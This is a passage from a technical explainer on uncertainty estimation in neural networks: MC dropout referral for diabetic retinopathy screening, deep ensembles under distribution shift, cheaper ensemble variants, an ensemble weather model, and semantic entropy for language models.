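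When the mild-disease network referred 20% of the scans, its accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% with random referral. Random referral does not change the average difficulty of the remaining scans, so the difference comes from the uncertainty estimate. Without referral, the network would make about 13 errors in 100 scans. With referral, it would make at most 8 errors on the 80 scans it keeps, so at least 5 errors would be among the 20 referred scans. Errors were therefore at least two and a half times as common among the referred scans as among the rest, but up to 8 of the 13 could still go unreviewed.

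Accuracy depends on the cut-off probability above which the network classifies a scan as diseased, here 0.5. Leibig and colleagues therefore also measured AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher disease probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC measures the quality of the network's diagnoses, while error AUROC measures the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

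| Test images and task | AUC, none referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, worse than mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) requires screening to detect at least 85% of eyes with sight-threatening disease and to clear at least 80% of the others. The networks met this standard on the Messidor images without referring any scans to a doctor. On the Kaggle images, they had to refer up to 20% of scans, depending on the network and the task.

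Using a better network could improve results about as much as referring scans. Leibig and colleagues also tested JFnet, a network from a successful competitor in the Kaggle contest, which combines the images of a patient's two eyes. Without referral, JFnet had an AUC of 0.911 for mild disease and 0.947 for moderate disease, roughly what their own networks reached after referring 20% of scans. Referring 30% raised JFnet's AUCs to 0.932 and 0.956, a smaller improvement than referral gave their own networks.

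### Softmax probabilities and Gaussian processes

Repeated runs are worthwhile only if they pick out errors better than a single ordinary run. To check this, Leibig and colleagues switched dropout off and referred the scans with the highest softmax entropy, those with a disease probability closest to 0.5. AUC improved less than with MC dropout. For mild disease, softmax referral was worse than random referral until about 30% of scans had gone to the doctor.

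The researchers blame poor calibration, because the rule refers the wrong scans if a stated probability of 0.5 does not correspond to an even chance of disease. They conclude that the task needs Bayesian methods, but one comparison of this kind cannot support so strong a claim. Referral worked about equally well when they ranked scans by the entropy of the averaged dropout prediction instead of the standard deviation, so the advantage did not depend on using the spread.

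Leibig and colleagues also compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process fitted to the 512 values in the network's last hidden layer. The Gaussian process did as well as MC dropout when no scans were referred, but worse at every level of referral. The preferred fitting method did not converge, so the researchers used a cruder approximation that tends to underestimate uncertainty. The Gaussian process was also given only the network's final features, computed without dropout. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-fitted Gaussian process would have done.

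### Which scans were uncertain

The most uncertain scans mainly had grades on either side of the border between healthy and diseased, which were grades 0 and 1 for the mild-disease task and grades 1 and 2 for the moderate-disease task. At intermediate levels of uncertainty, the mix of grades was close to that of the whole test set, so the estimate did more than pick out borderline grades.

A second check used the patient's other eye. Between 5% and 10% of the images in the diseased category belonged to patients whose other eye had the opposite label, which leaves the patient's overall status unclear. In one example, with the referral cut-off at a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from such patients, compared with about 8% of the images not referred. The network received only one eye at a time, so it could not have used the disagreement directly.

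The results on unfamiliar images were mixed. Leibig and colleagues tested the networks on 49,101 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 categories of everyday things. A useful uncertainty estimate should be very high for a photograph that does not show an eye. Average uncertainty was higher for these photographs than for the Kaggle or Messidor scans, especially in the moderate-disease network, but the values overlapped with those for the Kaggle scans, many of which also had high uncertainty. Messidor had the lowest average uncertainty, even though its scans came from outside the training collection.

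An anomaly detector separated the everyday photographs much more clearly. The researchers trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the 512 features of the Kaggle training scans, and it reconstructed the features of ImageNet photographs badly. A clinic that wants to catch unusable images therefore needs a separate check.

### Kept scans and the whole process

No doctor read the referred scans in this experiment. The scores cover only the scans that the network kept, so the curves do not show how accurate the network and doctor would be together. If $c$ is the coverage, the error rate of the whole process is

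$$\text{error}_{\text{total}} = c \cdot \text{error}_{\text{kept}} + (1-c)\cdot \text{error}_{\text{doctor}}$$

where the last term is the doctor's error rate on the referred scans. With 20% referred and an error rate of 10% on the rest, a perfect doctor would bring the total down to 8%. A doctor who was wrong about a quarter of the referred scans would leave it at 13%, the same as the network alone. The kept-scan curve is identical in both cases.

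That makes it important to know whether doctors find the same scans hard. Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues (2020) examined this with experienced physicians in *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks*. They estimated uncertainty with test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of the same photograph instead of varying the network. They report that the estimate was well calibrated and that the physicians also had difficulty with the scans it marked as uncertain.

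This supports the estimate, since it suggests that the network's uncertainty reflects real ambiguity in the images. It also means that doctors are referred the scans they are most likely to misread, so their error rate on ordinary scans is probably lower than $\text{error}_{\text{doctor}}$.

Accuracy on the kept scans also gives missed disease and false alarms equal weight. In a screening programme, a patient whose scan looks diseased would normally see a specialist anyway, so referring an uncertain "diseased" scan changes little. Most of the benefit has to come from referring uncertain "healthy" scans. To judge that benefit, a clinic would need to know how many diseased eyes the network had confidently labelled healthy.

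*RetinaGuard* (2026), a paper on triage for several eye diseases, likewise describes the 2017 result as an improvement on the retained cases. It says that later methods go further by learning when to pass a case to a clinician, and that one of them made clinicians and AI together more accurate at screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis.

### A new country and more severe disease

Referral still worked on Messidor, a new collection, which was an encouraging result under distribution shift. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) set harder tests in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, using the same Kaggle images and a larger network. They compared MC dropout, deep ensembles and several other methods, with moderate or worse disease as the cut-off.

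The first test used networks trained only on eyes with at most moderate disease to classify 3,524 scans of severe and proliferative disease. Accuracy rose steadily as more scans went to the doctor, and MC dropout reached 100% with about half of them referred. An ordinary network also reached 100%, but only at a considerably higher referral rate. Referral may have worked well on these unfamiliar cases because severe disease has many of the same signs as moderate disease, in a stronger form. Even so, the ordinary network and two of the Bayesian methods missed disease in many scans and gave them low uncertainty, so a referral rule would not have sent those scans to a doctor.

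In the second test, Band and colleagues trained the networks on the Kaggle images, which came from the United States, and tested them on 2,929 scans from India. The Indian scans were noisier and came from different equipment and a different patient population.

| Method and test country | AUC, none referred | AUC, 50% referred | AUC, 70% referred | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
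|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, US | 0.914 | 0.953 | 0.974 | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| MC dropout, India | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Ordinary network, US | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.949 | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Ordinary network, India | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Mean-field inference, US | 0.833 | 0.855 | 0.882 | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| Mean-field inference, India | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

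Before any referral, every method had a higher AUC in India than in the United States. But as MC dropout referred more Indian scans, its AUC on the remaining ones fell from 0.940 to 0.653, whereas random referral would have left it at about 0.940 on average. The AUC of deep ensembles, which had scored below MC dropout on all six measures in the United States, also fell, from 0.942 to 0.674. A hospital that checked only the AUC before referral would have missed these drops and concluded that the system had transferred well.

 

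Band and colleagues conclude that, in India, referring scans by most methods' uncertainty estimates was no better than referring them at random. Referring half the scans did reduce MC dropout's error rate on the rest there, from 13.2% to 11.9%, but in the United States it reduced the rate from 9.1% to 2.6%. Accuracy and AUC can move in opposite directions when one class dominates the scans that aren't referred. Suppose 90 healthy eyes and 10 diseased ones remain after referral, and the network gives all 100 the same low probability of disease. Its accuracy is 90%, but its AUC is 0.5 and it misses every diseased eye.

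Mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate bell curve to each weight, had one of the two lowest AUCs on the American scans before referral. On the Indian scans, it was one of the few methods whose AUC was higher with 70% of scans referred than with none. The American results therefore did not show which methods would work well on the Indian scans.

The American figures also weaken the 2017 case against softmax probabilities. The ordinary network's error rate fell from 11.4% to 4.1% when it referred half the scans, and its AUC rose too. MC dropout did better, but its network was also more accurate before any scans were referred.

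### Retests in 2026

Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared uncertainty estimates on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. They used three model configurations each for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The spread of a five-member ensemble was worse at ranking errors than the plain softmax probability in all nine combinations of disease and model.

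The design probably put the ensemble at a disadvantage. Jebeli and colleagues froze the pretrained part of each model and trained only the last layer, so the five members shared all their image features and could not differ much in their predictions. The finding applies to this low-compute form of ensemble, and fully separate networks might do better.

Test-time augmentation had the most uneven results. With one general-purpose model, the researchers measured the share of scans the system could keep while holding its error rate to 5%. Augmentation raised that share from 4.7% with softmax to 57.3% for macular degeneration, and from 43.7% to 60.8% for glaucoma. Averaging over altered copies of a scan changes the predictions as well as their ranking, so better uncertainty estimates may not explain all of the gain. For diabetic retinopathy, augmentation ranked errors worse than softmax did, and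 none of the methods could keep more than 6.0% of scans at that error rate with any of the three models. These models were worse than the 2017 networks at separating diseased from healthy eyes, with an AUC of about 0.8 for retinopathy, though they were tested on different images.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) compares referring uncertain scans with lowering the network's cut-off, a comparison missing from the earlier referral curves. Lowering the cut-off, the probability at which the network calls a scan diseased, reduces missed disease without any uncertainty estimate but causes more false alarms. On the Indian collection, accuracy and specificity (the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared) were much higher among the scans kept after referring uncertain ones than they were after lowering the cut-off until no disease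 was missed.

The advantage did not carry over reliably to a second collection. One Bayesian model trained on images from that collection still gave useful referrals. A different model, trained on the Indian scans, was poor at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones in the second collection, and its uncertainty estimates did not reliably flag the diseased eyes it missed.

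## Training several networks and measuring their disagreement

MC dropout takes all its predictions from one set of trained weights, while a deep ensemble takes them from several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the version that most researchers now use.

### Network committees

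The idea of combining networks is much older. Hansen and Salamon published *Neural network ensembles* in 1990, and for the next 25 years researchers used committees of networks mainly to raise accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby explained in 1995 why a committee helps. If network $m$ predicts $\hat y_m$, the committee's average is $\bar y$ and the true value is $y$, then

$$(\bar y - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat y_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat y_m - \bar y)^2$$

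The squared error of a committee's average prediction is the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose two networks predict 4 and 8 and the true value is 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5, and the variance is 4, so the committee's prediction of 6 has a squared error of 1. If the true value were 20, the variance would still be 4, but the committee's squared error would be 196. Disagreement measures exactly how much averaging reduces squared error, but not how much error remains, so only experiments can show whether disagreement picks out errors.

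An ensemble of identical networks is no better than a single network, so its members have to differ. Bagging, a popular method, trains each member on a random resample of the data. A resample as large as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because some appear more than once. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. Different random starting weights and a different order of examples were enough to make the networks differ, and every network could learn from all the data.

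### The recipe

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability for each class or, for a quantity, a mean and a variance.
2. Give each of $M$ copies its own random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
3. Train each copy on the whole training set, in its own random order, using a proper scoring rule as the loss.
4. Average the predicted probabilities.

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predicted probability distribution once the outcome is known. It is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is proper. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected score (using natural logarithms) is −0.61 for a forecast of 70%, −0.76 for 90% and −0.69 for 50%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the 70% forecast from the 90% one, because any forecast above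 50% leads to the same answer. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative of the logarithmic score, so most classifiers are already trained with a proper scoring rule.

The original method optionally included adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. This helped with handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. Researchers have generally left it out of later tests.

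Quantities need a bigger change, because engineers usually train such networks on squared error and get a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had the network output a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, with the loss

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

Predicting a small variance lowers the first term but increases the second whenever the predicted mean is wrong. For a given squared error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals that squared error. The network therefore learns to predict a large variance for the kinds of input on which its errors tend to be large.

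The ensemble's mean and variance are

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m \qquad\qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2$$

If five networks predict means of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble's mean is 5 and its variance is 1.4. Disagreement between the networks accounts for only 0.4 of that variance.

For classes, the same paper measures disagreement by adding up the KL divergence of each network's prediction from the average:

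$$\text{disagreement} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_m \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

This is $M$ times the mutual information, so it puts cases in the same order.

### Why disagreement alone gave intervals that were too narrow

A common shortcut was to train several networks on squared error and use only the variance of their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on a large dataset for predicting the year a song came out. The 80% intervals from five such networks contained only 20% of the actual years. When the networks also learned a variance, the intervals contained about the right share.

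If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, an 80% interval should extend 1.28 standard deviations on each side, whereas an interval containing 20% of outcomes extends 0.25. The spread between the networks was therefore about a fifth of what it should have been.

This happens because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average year of all songs with similar features. With plenty of data, all five networks learn nearly the same average, even though songs that sound alike can come from different decades. The networks' disagreement therefore doesn't measure this spread in years, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

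On the Boston house-price data, an ensemble of five networks trained on squared error had a log-likelihood of −17.28, and an ensemble of ten had −10.61. A single network with a learned variance had −2.55, and an ensemble of five such networks had −2.41, so nearly all of the improvement came from learning the variance. Ensembling helped more in an experiment with only 20 training points on a cubic curve, where it improved the uncertainty estimates most at inputs far from the data.

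### Comparison with MC dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared five-network ensembles with the published MC dropout results on ten regression datasets. The ensembles had a better log-likelihood on eight datasets and a very slightly worse one on the other two. But their average predictions had larger errors on eight of the ten, often by less than the margin of uncertainty. The researchers attribute the larger errors to the networks optimising likelihood rather than squared error.

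The comparison does not isolate the effect of using several networks, because MC dropout assumed the same noise level for every input, while the ensembles learned a separate variance for each input. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, MC dropout scored −1.99, one network with a learned variance already reached −1.61, and five such networks reached −1.38.

The ensembles also improved accuracy in classification. On ImageNet, the top answer was wrong for 22.2% of photographs with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Log-likelihood improved too, with most of the gain coming from the first five networks.

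Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then tested networks on classes they had never seen, by showing images of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. As the number of networks grew, the ensemble's predictive entropy on letters rose much faster than that of MC dropout with the same number of passes. For some letters, MC dropout still assigned almost all the probability to a single digit. The results were similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of animals and vehicles. The ensemble also had a weakness, since its members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

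The researchers tested what this would mean for deferral by mixing digits with letters and scoring only the answers above a chosen confidence threshold. Every letter counted as an error, because the networks could answer only with a digit. MC dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble was much more accurate. The researchers suggest passing low-confidence cases to a person or a simpler model, but they did not test either option.

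### Why random starts lead to different predictions

Training lowers the loss in small steps, like walking downhill across a landscape with one dimension for every weight. Networks that start from different random weights usually end in different valleys. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) examined whether these networks also make different predictions.

Fort and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and compared networks trained from different starting weights with snapshots taken during a single training run. The snapshots had similar weights and gave similar answers, while the separately trained networks had weights almost at right angles to each other and often gave different answers. They also produced variants of a finished network by using dropout, taking random steps away from its weights, and sampling from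 two kinds of bell curve fitted to its weights from late in training. All of these variants made predictions close to the original network's, even when their weights had moved a long way.

On unfamiliar images of house numbers, separately started networks disagreed the most, with an average disagreement of 0.384. The average was 0.153 between snapshots of one run, 0.155 between networks reached by random steps, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two bell-curve methods.

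Inaccurate networks can disagree simply because they make many mistakes, so the researchers also compared disagreement at similar levels of accuracy. Separately started networks had the best combination of accuracy and disagreement, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with stronger networks. This helps explain why MC dropout often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, since its masks all produce variations on a single solution.

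Starting networks from separate weights still does not make their errors independent. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time on ten classes would give different answers to 18.9% of images if their mistakes were unrelated. Fort and colleagues found that real networks disagreed less than this kind of limit, so they must share some mistakes.

A straight line between two trained networks in different valleys crosses a region of high loss, but researchers have found curved paths of low loss between every pair they have examined. Accuracy stays fairly constant along such a path while individual predictions change. Fort and colleagues also varied the sources of randomness separately and found that the starting weights and the order of the examples both contributed to disagreement, with the starting weights contributing more. Even with the same starting weights and order, predictions differed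 between runs on graphics processors.

### Corrupted photographs and other shifts

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ten-network ensembles with several other methods under distribution shift. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, including blurring, at five levels of severity. One of the other methods was temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a single number chosen on held-out data to improve calibration.

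The table shows expected calibration error in percentage points across the distorted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
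| MC dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

MC dropout's median calibration on CIFAR-10 was about as good as the ensemble's, but the ensemble was much better calibrated under the most damaging distortions. Temperature scaling had been fitted to undistorted images, so it worked well on those and became less reliable as the distortion increased. Every method got worse as the distribution shift increased.

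Other methods matched or beat ensembles in some tests. Mean-field variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, the researchers simulated shift by replacing category labels with random ones. Ensembles were best on most measures until the replacement rate passed about 60%, when MC dropout overtook them on the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The ensemble's median calibration error on this dataset was 10.0 points, no better than the single network's 9.7. In the Indian eye-scan test described earlier, referral by ensemble uncertainty failed in much the same way as referral by MC dropout.

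In a test on bacterial DNA, networks learned ten classes of bacteria and then received sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Ensembles did best, but when they gave an answer a probability of at least 90%, they were right less than 65% of the time, so a clinic or laboratory that automatically accepted those answers would have accepted many errors.

Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Predicting with five networks takes about as much computation as five full dropout passes, but the ensemble also needs five training runs and five times the storage.

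### Whether one larger network would do as well

Comparing an ensemble of five networks with one of its members is not quite fair, because the ensemble has five times as many weights. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a larger single network with the same accuracy can provide the same benefits.

Their first argument concerns disagreement as a warning of unfamiliar data. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

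$$1-\sum_c \bar p(c)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(1-\sum_c p_m(c)^2\Big) + \sum_c \text{variance}(c)$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks and the second is their disagreement. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, as earlier work had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average individual uncertainty, the difference almost vanished, so disagreement added almost no evidence that an image came from a shifted dataset. Across ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, the difference was either a few percentage points or statistically insignificant. They also ran exact Bayesian inference on a problem small enough to allow it. This did show extra variance on unfamiliar data after the same adjustment, so the test could detect the effect where it existed.

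The second argument compares an ensemble with a single wider network. Four ResNet-18s, a standard image classifier, had almost the same Brier score when combined as the wider network, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, and they tended to do so on the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the new ones. Since the variance between members equals the average gain in Brier score from combining them, Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement largely indicates where a bigger network would help.

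They also plotted performance on ordinary data against performance on shifted data for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Ensembles, including those that combined different designs, followed the same trend as single networks. Their improvement on shifted data was about what one would expect from their improvement on ordinary data.

A single network that matches the ensemble may be hard to find. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of their single networks and saw no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium to strong shift. This is consistent with the claim by Abe and colleagues, which covers only networks that already perform as well as the ensemble. Abe and colleagues accept that such a network is not always easy to train, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. In practice, the choice between a single network and an ensemble often depends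 on which gives the better result for a given amount of computation.

A stronger objection is that their shifted images still showed the classes the networks had learned, so the results do not cover cases such as a digit classifier receiving a letter. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested a single network and several kinds of ensemble on ImageNet, all built on ResNet-50. The single network was highly competitive when the models could decline to answer the most uncertain photographs, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting photographs very unlike the training set. The single network was no larger than one ensemble member, so the benchmark does not show whether a larger one would have closed the gap.

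The small regression experiments also favour ensembles. In the test with a gap in the training data, MC dropout's interval was too narrow, and pooling separately trained networks restored much of the missing width. Abe and colleagues expect many of their findings to depend on their classifiers having enough capacity to fit the training data completely.

The evidence therefore gives little reason to prefer an ensemble to an equally accurate single network when choosing which familiar-looking cases to defer. The case for ensembles is stronger when inputs may be unlike anything in the training set, but even then calibration can distort comparisons. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard, but they cite work showing that their advantage shrinks once researchers calibrate the individual networks properly.

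### Cheaper ensembles and shared pretrained networks

Training a network five times is practical for a small image classifier but often not for a very large model, so researchers have looked for ways to get several predictions from one run. A snapshot ensemble consists of copies of the same network saved at several points during training. Fort and colleagues' measurements suggest that these copies tend to resemble one another.

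BatchEnsemble shares one matrix of weights $W$ between all members and gives each member two short lists of numbers, $r_m$ and $s_m$, that rescale it:

$$W_m = W \odot (r_m s_m^{\top})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry. For a layer joining 1,000 units to 1,000 others, five separate networks need 5 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. Results conflict on whether the members differ enough. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that BatchEnsemble closely matched a single network in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, and that its members were nearly identical on handwritten digits. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) finds it comparable to a deep ensemble on tabular data and time series. The different kinds of data may explain the conflict. In a network that processes a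 series one step at a time, the rescaling acts at every step, so small differences between members may have more chance to build up.

Other methods use a single network instead of an ensemble. One, SNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and restricts the earlier layers so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in the network's internal representations. Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP matches deep ensembles on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, with about as much computation as one ordinary pass. They also cite evidence that estimates from single-pass methods like this are sensitive to the network's design and training.

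Many current systems start from a large pretrained network, and the way to build an ensemble from one that takes the least computation is to share it and train several small output layers on top. This limits disagreement in two ways. If the shared part turns a strange image into features that look familiar, every output layer receives the same misleading features. And if each output layer is a single linear layer trained on fixed features, the usual classification loss has no separate local minima, so training from different random starts tends towards the same solution. The members then differ very little, as probably happened in the 2026 eye-scan tests.

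Researchers have tried to make the output layers differ more, for instance by giving each its own loss function, penalising similar predictions or adding dropout to each. Another option is to branch earlier, so that the members share only the first part of the network. This allows more disagreement but requires more training and storage. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe work by Kirsch (2025) suggesting that the problem may also affect large models without an explicitly shared base. Parts of one large network can already act like an ensemble, and several such networks may then disagree much less than one would expect from their number.

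### Weather forecasts from four networks

Meteorologists have long used "ensemble" to mean a set of forecasts made from slightly different conditions or models. Google DeepMind's weather model FGN combines that practice with a deep ensemble of four networks, each trained from a separate random start. Each network uses random noise to produce 14 forecasts of the next 15 days, for a total of 56 (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*).

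Each network takes the two most recent states of the global weather and predicts the state six hours later, then repeats the process from its own output. At every step, the program draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network, which has much the same effect as slightly changing its weights. The same numbers affect the whole globe, which encourages variations that are consistent across neighbouring regions. Alet and colleagues use this noise to represent aleatoric uncertainty, such as the effects of weather too fine for the data to record, and the differences between the four networks to represent epistemic uncertainty.

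The noise resembles MC dropout in that it varies the run, but training treats it differently. For each training example, the network makes two noisy forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of every quantity. If the actual value is $y$, the loss is

$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2} - \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

This is an estimate of the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for forecasts of quantities. The first term is smaller when the forecasts are close to the outcome, and the second offsets the penalty that the first places on spread. On average, the loss is lowest when the spread matches the real uncertainty. Ordinary dropout training doesn't compare predictions from two masks in this way, so it doesn't directly adjust their spread to the size of the errors.

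FGN scored better than GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous leading model, on 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast time, with an average improvement of 6.5%. The spread of its forecasts also closely matched the size of its errors. For tropical cyclones, its average predicted track was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead. The probability that a cyclone passes through a given place is the share of the 56 forecasts in which it does. Google DeepMind's Weather Lab website publishes forecasts from an experimental extension of FGN that predicts cyclones directly.

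Having four networks only partly explains these results. FGN's networks are also about three times the size of GenCast's, and a smaller version of FGN with one network still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

Each network took about three days to train and used 490 chip-days of computation, so the full set used almost 2,000 chip-days. A single 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one chip, and the 56 forecasts can run in parallel. During validation, one network produced some unstable forecasts. The team found the fault by checking how the forecasts' variation was distributed between large and small spatial scales, and replaced the network with one trained from a different random start.

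## Asking a language model the same question several times

Few organisations can afford a deep ensemble of large language models. But a single model can give different answers to the same question, because the software around it picks each word by a random draw. Researchers therefore ask the question about ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning.

### Sampling, temperature and wording

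A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software uses the softmax probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. In greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. In sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

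A higher temperature makes the draws more varied. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 2. Temperature scaling does the same division to improve calibration, but here the division affects which text the model generates.

How much the answers disagree therefore depends partly on a setting the user chooses. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion weights answered a multiple-choice question with D, and the token entropy was zero, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If the entropy had been zero during sampling, all five would have been D, so the samples probably came from different settings than the entropy measurement, such as a higher temperature. The disagreement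 was still useful because it led the system to pass the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

Unlike MC dropout, sampling leaves the network unchanged. The samples show the spread of one model's output distribution, but not whether a model trained from another random start would answer differently. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classes this spread as aleatoric. The label is awkward because a model often spreads its probability over several answers when its training data did not settle the question, and more data could reduce that spread.

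A bigger problem is that different sentences can mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France that answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). The entropy over the two meanings is only 0.33 nats, so most of the uncertainty is about how to phrase the answer rather than which city to name.

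### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to measure only the uncertainty about meaning. It takes three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

In the second step, a language model checks whether two answers entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The check has to include the question, since "Paris" on its own makes no claim. Two answers go into the same group only if the entailment holds in both directions. "He was born in May 1950" entails "He was born in 1950", but not the reverse, so they go into different groups. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their automatic check was right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

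If $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about the capital of Australia. Six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne.

| Meaning | Answers | $p(c)$ | $-p(c)\ln p(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
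| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If each wording were counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, even if all ten meant Canberra.

This example uses discrete semantic entropy, which estimates each group's probability by counting answers, so it works even when a company does not release its model's token probabilities. The standard version instead adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group. The formula above, from 2024, weights each group by its probability. The 2023 version by Kuhn and colleagues took the unweighted average of $-\ln p(c)$ over the groups, which would give 1.34 nats here.

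Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four OPT language models with 2.7 to 30 billion weights. On trivia questions, ten samples from the largest model contained an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an error AUROC of 0.83, while counting the meanings scored 0.79. On questions about a passage of text, the scores were 0.77 and 0.66. The best temperature was 0.5, because lower settings gave too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

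### The *Nature* study

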